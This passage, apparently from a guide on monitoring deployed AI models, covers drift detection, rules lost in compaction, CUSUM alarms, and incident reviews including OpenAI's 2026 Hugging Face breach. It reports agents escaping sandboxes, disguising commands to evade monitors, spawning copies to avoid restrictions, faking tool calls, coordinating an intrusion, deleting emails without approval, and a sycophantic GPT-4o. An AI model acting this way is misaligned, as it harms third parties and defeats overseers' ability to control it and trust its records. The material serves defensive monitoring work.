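An operator can distinguish a coordinated campaign from many unrelated users by checking whether the sessions complement or merely repeat each other. Students tend to work through the same steps, while the parts of a divided task differ, and later parts use the results of earlier ones. This test will sometimes fail, because a software team also divides its work and passes on results. Any such monitor is also limited by how well it can connect accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun,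 Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that without reliable links, it may be impossible to stop harmful tasks divided across accounts while keeping false refusals rare.

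## Sudden changes in how a model answers

The curt answer in the shop's log may have been limited to that session or part of a change that affected every customer. To find out which, the operator has to compare the session's late answers with its early ones, and then compare today's answers across all sessions with last week's.

### Shifts of persona

A persona is the character a model presents to the user. Developers train chat models to play a helpful assistant, but a model can slip out of that role in the middle of a conversation. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this from the inside, using three models with published weights: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers the network computes while it writes. The Assistant Axis is the direction that separates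 the ordinary assistant from the other characters:

axis = mean activations as assistant − mean activations in all other roles

The position of an answer along this axis indicates how much the model is behaving like its usual self.

Other language models then played users in 100 conversations on each of four topics, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models being tested stayed close to the assistant when the topic was coding or writing. They moved well away from it when a user talked about emotional problems or asked philosophical questions about AI.

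Drift can be sudden, because the user's latest message mattered most. Its meaning explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the answer had moved from the previous one. A sudden shift of persona may therefore reflect a change of subject, as when a user stops debugging a spreadsheet and starts talking about her divorce.

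A shift away from the assistant persona only moderately predicts harmful answers. Lu and colleagues put models into different roles and asked them 440 harmful questions. A role's distance from the assistant persona correlated with its rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, explaining roughly 15–27% of the variation. Angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant persona, but the demons gave more harmful answers.

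An operator who flagged users whenever a model's answers suddenly changed would flag many people in distress. In one case study, Llama 3.3 drifted while talking to a simulated user in emotional distress and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. The fault there was in the model, so an operator who sees this signal should check the model's answers and help the user. The signal is not a reason to restrict the account.

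### A drift detector that never reads the answers

Operators who rent a model usually can't see its activations and have to work with text. Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, describes a detector for this situation, intended for programming agents that forget rules or invent past agreements during long sessions. Compass compares each user prompt with 60 short texts called anchors, of which 25 describe good working habits and 35 describe bad ones, such as writing a secret key directly into a file. It uses embeddings to compute a score:

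drift score = mean similarity to the 3 closest good anchors − mean similarity to the 3 closest bad anchors

If a prompt has a mean similarity of 0.45 to the good anchors and 0.50 to the bad ones, the score is −0.05. This is below the limit of −0.032, so Compass adds a warning to the model's input.

At best, Compass recognises requests that might lead a model to misbehave. It doesn't measure the model's behaviour, because it never processes the answers. If a user asks the model to write the key into the file, Compass issues a warning even if the model refuses. If the user types "go on" and the model breaks a rule from an hour ago, the message gives Compass almost no sign of a problem.

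The evidence is weak even for that narrower task. Compass had an AUROC of 0.84 on 100 prompts that Wang wrote. This rose to 0.92 only after ten examples modelled on its mistakes on those same prompts were added to the anchors. The abstract reports 0.83 on prompts from real sessions, but the section about that test lists the results as still to come.

The warnings did little to change behaviour. Wang gave 20 prompts to six models with and without the warning, and a seventh model rated the answers. The average rating rose from 0.83 to 0.84, which could easily be chance. Of the four separate ratings, only the one for resisting invented history improved significantly. But if the warnings had no effect and the four tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be 19%.

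The software around an agent often inserts its own notices into the same channel as the user's messages. Filtering them out is useful for any monitor that reads prompts, and Wang estimates that doing so removed about 80% of false alerts.

Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, use both prompts and answers. Their measure captures how much a message narrows down the one that follows it:

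contribution = 1 − H(next | previous, current) / H(next | previous)

H is entropy, here the uncertainty about the next message given what one already knows. Suppose the model's last answer leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about its next one, and the user's new prompt reduces this to 1.5. The prompt removes a quarter of the uncertainty, so its contribution is 0.25. A model that had lost track of the conversation would presumably respond less to each prompt, so the contribution should fall.

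When Hafez and colleagues replaced the current message with one from another turn, the prompts' contribution typically fell by 87–92%, so it depends on which messages belong together. But they could measure this contribution in only 36 of 58 conversations between a person and a model, and all 58 came from one author. They also say they did not test change points, alert thresholds, false-alarm rates or detection delays. For now, the measure is a candidate signal that an operator could record alongside others.

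### Instructions lost in a summary

Many applications save space by replacing the older part of a long conversation with a summary, a process called compaction. The summary usually preserves the task and the progress so far, but it may leave out a rule about how to do the task. If it does, the model continues fluently without the rule.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) demonstrated this with an agent that managed an email inbox. The user asked it to suggest deletions and not to act until told to. After about 100,000 tokens, the application compacted the conversation, and a scripted message asked the agent to continue but did not approve any deletions.

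| | Sessions with unapproved deletions |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule restated | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions. According to the published counts, the agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary lost the rule (37%). Keeping the rule therefore helps a lot but doesn't guarantee that the agent follows it.

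Whether a model still follows a rule after compaction depends more on the summary than on the model that reads it. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on nine tasks in which a rule prohibited a later request. None broke a rule while it was still in context, but after compaction they broke it in 30% of cases. Chen then varied which model wrote the summary. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of cases when it acted on its own summaries and in 53% when it acted on summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

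Violations rose most, by 50 percentage points, for ordinary company rules such as a spending limit. They rose by only 6 points for things that models tend to refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number. The shop's verification rule is an ordinary company rule, because a model has no reason apart from the rule to withhold an address from a polite customer.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) tests whether these results arise because models get worse when they have less of the conversation to go on. It compares summaries that keep the rules with summaries that omit them. Agents overstepped their limits in none of the cases where the summary kept the rules and in 87% of cases where it omitted them, so the missing rules, rather than the shorter text, caused the violations.

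How often rules disappear in practice is less certain. In their main tests, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept just 17% of the users' constraints on average. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that 81% survived in 44 real programming sessions. One reason for the gap may be that Wang and colleagues usually inserted a constraint once at the start of a long text, often one stitched together from separate conversations, where a summariser might reasonably judge it irrelevant. The constraints in the real sessions also included many descriptions of what to build, and those rarely disappeared:

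| Type of constraint in real sessions | Share lost |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

Summaries lose more rules as a long task goes on. In a separate experiment with three rules against cheating, Salle and colleagues found that about one rule was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth. Each summary builds on the one before, so a lost rule rarely comes back. But the agents began to cheat before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain how the cheating started. An operator who finds a missing rule should check whether the model was breaking it before it was lost.

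In a log, compaction appears as a sudden fall in input tokens, such as the one in the shop's session. An application that only clears old search results produces the same fall without losing any rules, so the operator should save the summaries and check each one against a list of standing rules. Storing the rules separately from the summary is safer still. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in a system prompt that the application preserved. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and keep a separate list of the rules users set during a conversation. The list retained 90–95% of those rules.

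### Answers stuck in a loop

Degenerate repetition is a cruder malfunction, in which a model writes the same words again and again, often until it reaches the length limit. It is also one of the easiest to detect, using the three-word groups that reveal near-duplicate requests:

repetition = 1 − distinct three-word groups / all three-word groups

Suppose the shop's assistant writes "the parcel is on its way" twenty times in a row. The answer has 120 words and 118 three-word groups, only six of which are distinct, so its repetition is 0.95. Most ordinary prose scores close to zero. Song lyrics, tables and program code can score much higher, and a user may have asked for the same sentence twenty times. A high score is stronger evidence of a malfunction if the log also shows that the answer ended because it reached the length limit.

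### Signals across all sessions

To find a change that affects everyone, the operator summarises each hour or day in a few numbers and compares them with the baseline.

| Signal | How to compute it | Possible malfunction | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Refusals / answers | An update made the model too cautious | More users ask about medicines during flu season |
| Answer length | Median output tokens | The system prompt went missing | The operator asked for shorter answers |
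| Error rate | Failed tool calls and unreadable outputs / requests | A new version formats its output differently | An outside service is down |
| Language | Share of answers in a different language from the prompt | A fault in how the model picks tokens | Many users want translations |
| User complaints | Negative ratings / answers | The answers really are worse | A redesign made the rating button easier to find |

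Each number varies by chance, and the variation depends on traffic. With a refusal rate of 2.5%, as in the LMSYS chats, a service with 10,000 answers a day has a standard deviation of about 0.16 percentage points from chance alone:

√(0.025 × 0.975 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0016

For a shop with 400 answers a day, a daily rate of 2.5% has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. A rise to 3% would therefore be unremarkable there, though it would be remarkable at a large service, where the standard error is much smaller.

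### Detecting a small but lasting change

The simplest alarm goes off when a single day is more than three standard deviations above average. It works well for dramatic failures but is slow to notice small, lasting changes. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a standard method from industrial quality control that adds up small deviations over time:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ − k)

Here x_t is today's value, μ is the baseline mean, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum starts at zero and can't go below it, and the alarm goes off when the sum exceeds a threshold h. CUSUM subtracts a fixed amount at each step, rather than a fraction of the total as the decaying counter for override attempts does, so any lasting rise larger than k will eventually trigger the alarm.

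In this invented example, the shop's refusal rate rises by about one standard deviation on day 5. The values are in standard deviations from the baseline, with k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Day | x_t − μ | S_t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| 11 | −0.1 | 3.0 |
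| 12 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| 13 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 14 | 1.2 | 5.2 (alarm) |

The alarm goes off on the tenth day of the change, although no single day was two standard deviations above the baseline. This delay is typical, because a one-unit rise adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 a day on average, so the sum takes about ten days to reach 5. The sum also roughly dates the change. It was last at zero on day 4, so the operator should look at what changed around day 5.

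Standard tables for k = 0.5 give the average number of observations before an alarm:

| Lasting rise in standard deviations | h = 4 | h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 336 | 930 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 38 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

With h = 5 and one observation a day, a false alarm occurs about once every two and a half years. The three-standard-deviation rule produces false alarms more often, about every 741 days, and is slower to detect a one-unit rise, taking 44 days on average.

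The more signals an operator monitors, the more frequent false alarms become. One signal checked hourly for rises would produce a false alarm about every 39 days, and checking for falls as well would halve that interval. Five independent signals, each checked hourly in both directions, would produce one about every four days.

These figures assume that the observations are independent and that the operator knows the true mean, but neither is quite true in practice. If the estimated baseline is too low by a quarter of a standard deviation, false alarms come about every 140 observations instead of every 930. An average over 16 days is typically off by that much, so two weeks of data make a poor baseline. Traffic also varies by day of the week, so it helps to compare each Monday with earlier Mondays.

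### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, three faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains in unusual detail why the company took weeks to find them.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. The second fault began on 25 August and occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts, or obvious mistakes in code. The third began a day later, when an error in the software that prepares the model for Google's chips sometimes excluded the most probable next token. Anthropic had unknowingly hidden this error with a workaround in December 2024, and exposed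 it by removing the workaround.

Users complained from early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's change in load balancing. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which protected customers but made the faults harder to reproduce.

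Averaging can hide the first fault. In an invented example, users complain about 1% of normal answers and 5% of answers from the wrong servers, and the operator counts 10,000 answers a day. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall complaint rate rises only from 1% to 1.032%, or about a third of a standard deviation, and CUSUM would take around three months to raise an alarm. If 16% of requests went to the wrong servers for a whole day, the rate would reach 1.64%, and CUSUM would probably raise an alarm that day.

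Splitting the same data by server makes the early fault much easier to see. The wrong servers would handle about 80 requests a day, leading to four complaints instead of the expected 0.8, a difference that would stand out within days. This requires a log that records which server answered each request.

Counting users as well as requests would also have helped. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one request sent to the wrong type of server. The routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Some users therefore had a consistently bad experience while others noticed nothing, and their reports seemed to contradict each other.

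The second fault should have been the easiest to detect, because Thai characters almost never belong in an answer to an ordinary English question. When a signal's baseline is close to zero, even a few cases are informative. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. It rolled back the second fault on 2 September and began fixing the other two on 4 September. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, *Model output quality* (2025), an incident notice on Anthropic's status page, reported measures against all the causes the company had found.

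### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

OpenAI's case was different because its usual signals looked good. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, confirm their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. By 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a short-lived fault could reach many people.

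OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the signals the company had before it released the update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

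User ratings were a particularly poor safeguard here. OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it says can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also used ratings as one of the measures in its trial with users. A model that learns to please its raters will tend to do well on that measure, whether or not its answers are any better.

A CUSUM set to detect only rising complaints would probably have stayed near zero. Monitoring both directions would have prompted the operator to ask why complaints had fallen, but a real improvement produces the same pattern. A more direct test is to send the old and new versions a fixed set of prompts in which the user is clearly wrong or proposes a reckless plan, and count how often each version agrees. Refusal rate, answer length and language would help little, since a flattering answer can be normal in all three.

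### An ordered check of causes

Once an operator has an approximate date for a change, it can work through the possible causes in order:

1. Check the model version. Look at the model that actually answered, since the name in the request may not have changed. If the version is new, send a sample of saved prompts to both versions several times each.
2. Check the system prompt. Compare the text before and after the change, and make sure that it still reached the model.
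3. Check the routing. Compare answers by server, region and type of hardware, and look for requests that a safety monitor diverted to a weaker model.
4. Check the context length. See whether the odd answers come from very long conversations or follow a sudden fall in input tokens.
5. Check the user mix. Compare answers within each topic, language and customer group.
6. Look for manipulation. Check whether the odd answers follow override attempts, come mainly from a few accounts, or involve the same outside document.

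The first four checks mostly compare fields in the log, so they are quick and don't require anyone to guess a user's intentions. The fifth needs a little arithmetic. Suppose a model refuses 2% of general questions and 10% of medical ones. If medical questions grow from 5% to 15% of traffic, the overall refusal rate rises from 2.4% to 3.2%, even though the model treats every question as before. A fixed set of test prompts helps here too, because its results don't depend on who is using the service.

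Manipulation comes last because the other causes are easier to confirm and a wrong accusation harms a customer. Manipulation is not always the least likely cause, however. If the assistant is giving out private addresses, the operator should stop that before looking for an explanation.

The shop would find the drop in input tokens at the fourth step. Even if it then confirms that the application had cut the system prompt, it should complete the last step and check the other requests from the customer's account.

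## Warning signs in the actions of AI agents

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, and at each step it may run a command, change a file or contact another computer. Its trajectory is the ordered record of every input it received and every action it took. A trajectory can contain evidence of manipulation or malfunction even when the agent's messages to the user look normal.

### What an agent's log adds

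Suppose the shop asks a programming agent to correct how the checkout page rounds tax. The log of this invented task might look like this:

| Step | Action | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read file | Tax calculation | Done |
| 2 | Run tests | Checkout page | 1 of 40 failed |
| 3 | Read web page | Forum thread about rounding | Done |
| 4 | Read file | Customer addresses | Permission denied |
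| 5 | Read file as administrator | Customer addresses | Permission denied |
| 6 | Connect | Server that no agent has contacted before | Connection refused |
| 7 | Edit file | Tax calculation | Done |
| 8 | Run tests | Checkout page | All passed |

The agent then truthfully reports that it has fixed the rounding. Someone who read only the conversation would have no reason to worry about steps 4 to 6.

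To see these steps, the operator has to log each command in full, the files it touched, the network destination, the account whose permissions the agent used, and any error. All three suspicious steps in this log are failures, which are easy to neglect because the attempted action didn't happen.

The forum thread may have contained a planted instruction to collect addresses, which would be prompt injection. The agent may instead have exceeded its authority without anyone steering it, for instance by looking for real addresses to test its fix on. The cause could also be a fault, such as a settings file that lists the wrong test data and server.

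### Six signals and how to compute them

| Signal | Usually points to | Legitimate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated identical actions | A fault | The agent is waiting for a slow job |
| Retries after a denied permission | An agent exceeding its authority | The user has just granted access |
| Actions unrelated to the task | Prompt injection or an agent exceeding its authority | The bug is in a distant part of the program |
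| A change of goal after reading outside material | Prompt injection | The user asked the agent to follow a web page's instructions |
| A new network destination | Prompt injection or an agent exceeding its authority | A supplier has moved its website |
| Unexpected communication between agents | Agents exceeding their authority | Two agents use the same store of downloaded files |

The operator can detect repeated actions with the same repetition score used for answers stuck in a loop, but applied to combinations of action, target and result instead of three-word groups. The shop's agent scores zero because it edited the code between two runs of the same tests and got different results. An agent that runs a failing test 20 times without changing anything scores 0.95. An agent that checks 20 times whether a long job has finished gets the same score, so the operator should also check the time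 between steps.

After an agent is denied permission, it is useful to count how often it tries to reach the same target again and to check whether it changes its method. Repeating the same attempt may be a crude response to a temporary error, but changing the method, such as by switching to an administrator account in step 5, suggests that the agent is treating the denial as an obstacle. The newsletter thezvi quotes an OpenAI report from July 2026 about a model that tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked the request, the model altered it to get past the scanner and told the user so.

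It is harder to calculate whether an action is related to the task. One method is to count how many earlier tasks of the same kind involved the same file or tool. If agents opened the customer addresses in 3 of 2,000 earlier checkout repairs, step 4 is rare enough to check. This doesn't work for a new kind of task, which has no history. The operator can instead ask a language model whether each step serves the user's request, but the answer will depend on how well that model understands the work.

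A change of goal is most suspicious soon after the agent has read something written by an outsider, but timing alone is weak evidence. If an agent reads outside material every five steps and the operator examines the three steps after each reading, those windows cover 60% of the trajectory, so about 60% of harmless changes of direction would fall inside one by chance. The operator can get better evidence by tracing where the details of an action first appeared. If the server address in step 6 appears in the forum thread and nowhere earlier in the log, the agent probably got it from the thread.

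Even then there may be no attacker. In another case from the July report, OpenAI had told a model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the public benchmark it was working on asked participants to submit results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. To follow the benchmark's instructions, the model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then posted the results publicly. In a log, this would look much like prompt injection, since outside text redirected the agent. But the benchmark's organisers had written ordinary instructions for participants. Blocking the benchmark's website would not have fixed the underlying problem, which was that the model exceeded its authority.

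An operator can find new destinations by comparing the addresses an agent contacts with a list of those that agents with the same job contacted in the past month. For an agent that processes invoices, one new address in a month may be worth checking. A research agent may visit forty new sites in a morning, so the amount of data it sends is a better signal than the number of sites. A list of destinations can also miss indirect traffic. If an approved internal service passes requests on to the internet, the agent's log may contain only the name of that service.

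Communication between agents is visible in logs when one agent writes something and an agent working on an unrelated task reads it. The operator can count the pairs of agents connected this way and compare them with the pairs it intended to connect. Agents often share stores of software packages, so two agents may ordinarily download the same package. The operator therefore also needs to check the contents for unusual exchanges, such as a file that contains a question followed by a file that contains the answer.

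### A monitor with fixed rules

In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) turned several of these ideas into LivePlan, a program that monitors software-repair agents and steps in when they seem stuck. Its monitor applies fixed rules, so the same trajectory always produces the same alarms.

The monitor acts after the agent has proposed a step but before the agent carries it out:

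1. It adds the step to a graph in which each distinct action or thought is a point and arrows connect the points in order of time.
2. It adds a letter to a string that records the phase of the work: navigating the code, reproducing the bug, patching it, or validating the patch.
3. It checks the graph for loops. An arrow back to an earlier point means that the agent has repeated an action, and several such loops mean that it is going round in circles.
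4. It checks the string for missing phases, such as a patch that the agent is about to submit without validation, and for more than seven consecutive steps in one phase.
5. If a rule matches, it sends the agent advice. It also blocks the proposed step if the agent is going in circles or skipping a phase, but at most five times in a row.

The advice may be a standard message or come from a second language model, which LivePlan calls only after a rule has matched and at most once every five steps. In the trajectory NNRPVVVVVVV, N stands for navigation, R for reproduction, P for patching and V for validation. The seven validation steps in a row don't raise an alarm for stagnation, but an eighth would.

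Liu and colleagues chose the seven-step limit from runs without LivePlan. In those runs, the longest stretch in one phase averaged 5.64 steps when the agent solved the task and 7.61 when it failed. These averages are close, so many successful runs probably cross the limit too.

Without LivePlan, agents broke at least one rule in 86% of runs on SWE-bench Pro and 78% of runs on SWE-bench Verified, two collections of real software bugs. About half the runs on SWE-bench Verified solved the task, so even if every failed run broke a rule, more than half of the successful ones did too. An operator who treated every broken rule as a sign of manipulation would investigate most ordinary runs. This matters less for LivePlan, because a false alarm usually leads only to an unnecessary piece of advice.

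### Compared with a language model that reads the trajectory

Liu and colleagues compared LivePlan with two methods that let a language model decide whether something is wrong. SAGE, an earlier system, has a language model read the whole trajectory after the run and write a new plan, and then starts the agent again. The other method consults a language model every five steps, whether or not there is a problem. The table gives the share of tasks solved on the Python part of SWE-bench Pro:

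| Agent's model | No help | SAGE | Every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 18.8% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 18.2% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 50.4% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

The methods differed most in how often they harmed runs that had been going well. Across the three models, 60 tasks that the agent had solved alone failed with SAGE, 44 with advice every five steps, and 11 with LivePlan. Liu and colleagues argue that a model instructed to diagnose and advise has an incentive to find a problem. In one of their examples, the agent had just opened the file containing the bug when the adviser told it to keep searching.

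Agents vary from run to run, so some of these changes are due to chance. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on tasks where two unaided runs had the same outcome, and LivePlan still came first, with gains of 3 to 10 percentage points. But the experiment includes no attacks and measures only whether advice helps an agent finish its work, so it doesn't show how accurately either kind of monitor detects misconduct.

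Fixed rules that check for loops and skipped phases can miss security violations. An agent could open a forbidden file, send it to a stranger and then repair the bug in the right order without breaking either rule. A language model that reads the full trajectory can assess what the steps accomplish together. OpenAI drew this lesson in its July report from the model that got past the scanner, noting that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve.

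Using a language model to read everything is slower and more expensive than using fixed rules. LivePlan's rules took a few milliseconds, while its language model added about 6 to 40 seconds on average, depending on the models and tasks. It makes sense to use fixed rules to count loops, denials and new destinations, and a language model to answer questions about purpose.

### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

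OpenAI described a monitor of the second kind in March 2026. It uses GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of the company's most powerful models, to read what internal coding agents saw, did and wrote in their reasoning. People review the more severe cases within 30 minutes. In five months, the monitor examined tens of millions of trajectories. It raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by staff, and none at the highest severity.

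If "tens of millions" means 30 million, the rate is one moderate alert per 30,000 trajectories. That is low enough for people to review the alerts, but it could result from either well-behaved agents or a monitor that misses many problems.

The monitor did find real misconduct. Some agents disguised commands to get past monitors, started other copies of themselves to avoid a restriction, or tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI concluded that the agents were too eager to complete the user's task and found no sign of sabotage or of goals beyond it.

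OpenAI also says that the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently, and others. This is reassuring but doesn't establish the monitor's recall, because employees report what they notice and a monitor is likely to flag the same things. Suppose that 50 of 200 bad trajectories are conspicuous because the agent deleted somebody's files, and that employees report 20 of those 50. If the monitor catches all 50 conspicuous cases but only 30 of the other 150, it has caught everything that employees reported, yet its recall is only 80 of 200, or 40%.

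Even catching all 20 bad cases in a random sample would leave some doubt about a monitor's recall, because a monitor with 86% recall has about a 5% chance of doing so (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). A better test is to plant bad trajectories of many kinds, including some that the monitor's developers haven't seen. OpenAI ran a partial version of this test in July, when it replayed situations in which a model had misbehaved. The improved safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged the misses to be of low severity. However, replays cover only misconduct that someone has already discovered.

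Coverage also limits what the monitor can find. It read 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The rest, about 30,000 of 30 million trajectories, came mainly from unusual local set-ups, which may well produce unusual behaviour. A model may also overlook misconduct by a closely related model, or even cover for it, so OpenAI has several monitors, including older models, read each trajectory.

### The loop that kept asking the time

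One of OpenAI's cases shows that an agent's words can mislead when read without the surrounding record. An automated loop asked an agent "What is the time" hundreds of times, and the agent's replies eventually turned hostile. It told the sender to delete a folder of access keys without asking for confirmation. Later, it claimed that an angry user was threatening to fire the sender, and it demanded that the sender ignore its instructions.

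A prompt injection filter could reasonably flag these replies, and a tone monitor would detect the change, but neither would show that the cause was a program repeatedly sending the same message. Counting identical incoming messages would have raised an alarm long before the replies became hostile and directed the operator to the source of the problem.

OpenAI thought that extreme confusion explained the replies better than a serious attempt at prompt injection. They can also be interpreted as an attempt to stop the questions by any means, although deleting access keys was an unlikely way to do that. The log doesn't contain enough evidence to choose between these explanations. Either way, the replies were dangerous because another agent receiving them might have obeyed.

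### The Hugging Face incident

The monitor described in March concentrated on coding agents. The July 2026 incident involved agents running ExploitGym, a security test in which agents try to find and exploit software weaknesses inside an isolated environment. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were running with reduced safeguards when they got around that isolation and then broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

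The traces began two months earlier. OpenAI gives the dates in a technical report:

| Date in 2026 | Trace | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared store of software packages | None listed |
| 26 May | Agents gain internet access, partly with information from such notes | Around this time, an internal team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
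| 27 June | A security tool reports a scan of the internal network | Responders trace it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity makes the package store fail | Responders find an unauthorised user and take the store offline |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start new message boards | None listed |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None listed at OpenAI |
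| 19 July | A security tool reports unusual requests linked to identity and permissions | OpenAI begins to stop the test |
| 20 July | Investigators find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI links the activity to the break-in |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. The alert on 19 July came more than eight days after agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's servers. Responders began to stop the test five and a half hours after the alert, and in that time agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's store.

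### What the agents' records contained

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the records over six days. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep separate, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

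Much of this activity would have been easy to distinguish from normal use. On 20 July, OpenAI copied about 20 million entries from the part of the package store that held the message board. About 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files. An initial inspection suggested that fewer than 5% of the rest came from normal use. An alarm for entries that match no real package would almost never have gone off in normal use, just as Thai characters almost never appear in Claude's English answers.

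Failure was another early sign. The test included 198 tasks (22% of the 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of them may be impossible. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the discussions. An operator who can't review every run could start with long ones that are making no progress.

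The incident partly fits each of the three explanations. The test was faulty because it included impossible tasks. The agents exceeded their authority when they looked for ways around those tasks, and many wrote that the attack was outside their assignment. Agents that reached the board received requests from other agents and may have treated them as instructions, which resembles prompt injection. No human planned the campaign or assigned its parts, unlike in the divided attacks described in the section on query patterns.

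The two investigations differ somewhat on the agents' purpose. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents expected the scorer to check whether they had solved the task in the permitted way, but as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched that check on.

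### What delayed recognition

Several people saw parts of the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

One likely reason is that the test provided an innocent explanation for almost everything. ExploitGym tasks require agents to attack software, so a network scan looks less alarming once responders know where it comes from. The responders on 27 June had correctly identified the source and found the message board, but they still had to determine whether the test permitted this particular activity. A legitimate cause explains a signal only if it also accounts for the target and the method.

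Information was also lost between teams. Some staff had known about the messages since May, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents were unaware of the board and its significance in early July. They therefore treated the package store's failure as a compromise of one service. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and restarted its security tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

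Finally, OpenAI had focused its monitoring of written reasoning on internal coding, while ExploitGym counted as research. The alerts came from tools that monitor networks and accounts, which can detect a scan but not an agent's reason for making it. OpenAI says the monitor it has since deployed would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate knowing what had happened and doesn't report how many false alarms the monitor would raise across all research. An earlier alert might also have received the same answer as the one on 27 June.

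### Records that agents can alter

The agents focused heavily on changing the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In these calls, the transcript shows one command but the system ran another. All the fakes they found were small, obvious tests, with the preparations visible in the transcripts, but they can't rule out that they missed better ones.

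OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the fakes in the transcripts that the outsiders received, unless the two statements refer to different runs or logs. In any case, an operator should compare an agent's own record with one the agent can't access, such as a network log from a separate machine.

The size of the record also caused problems. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to do most of the reading. The model once overlooked a large amount of data, and another time it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Its search for faked tool calls missed those made by the agent that had founded the message board.

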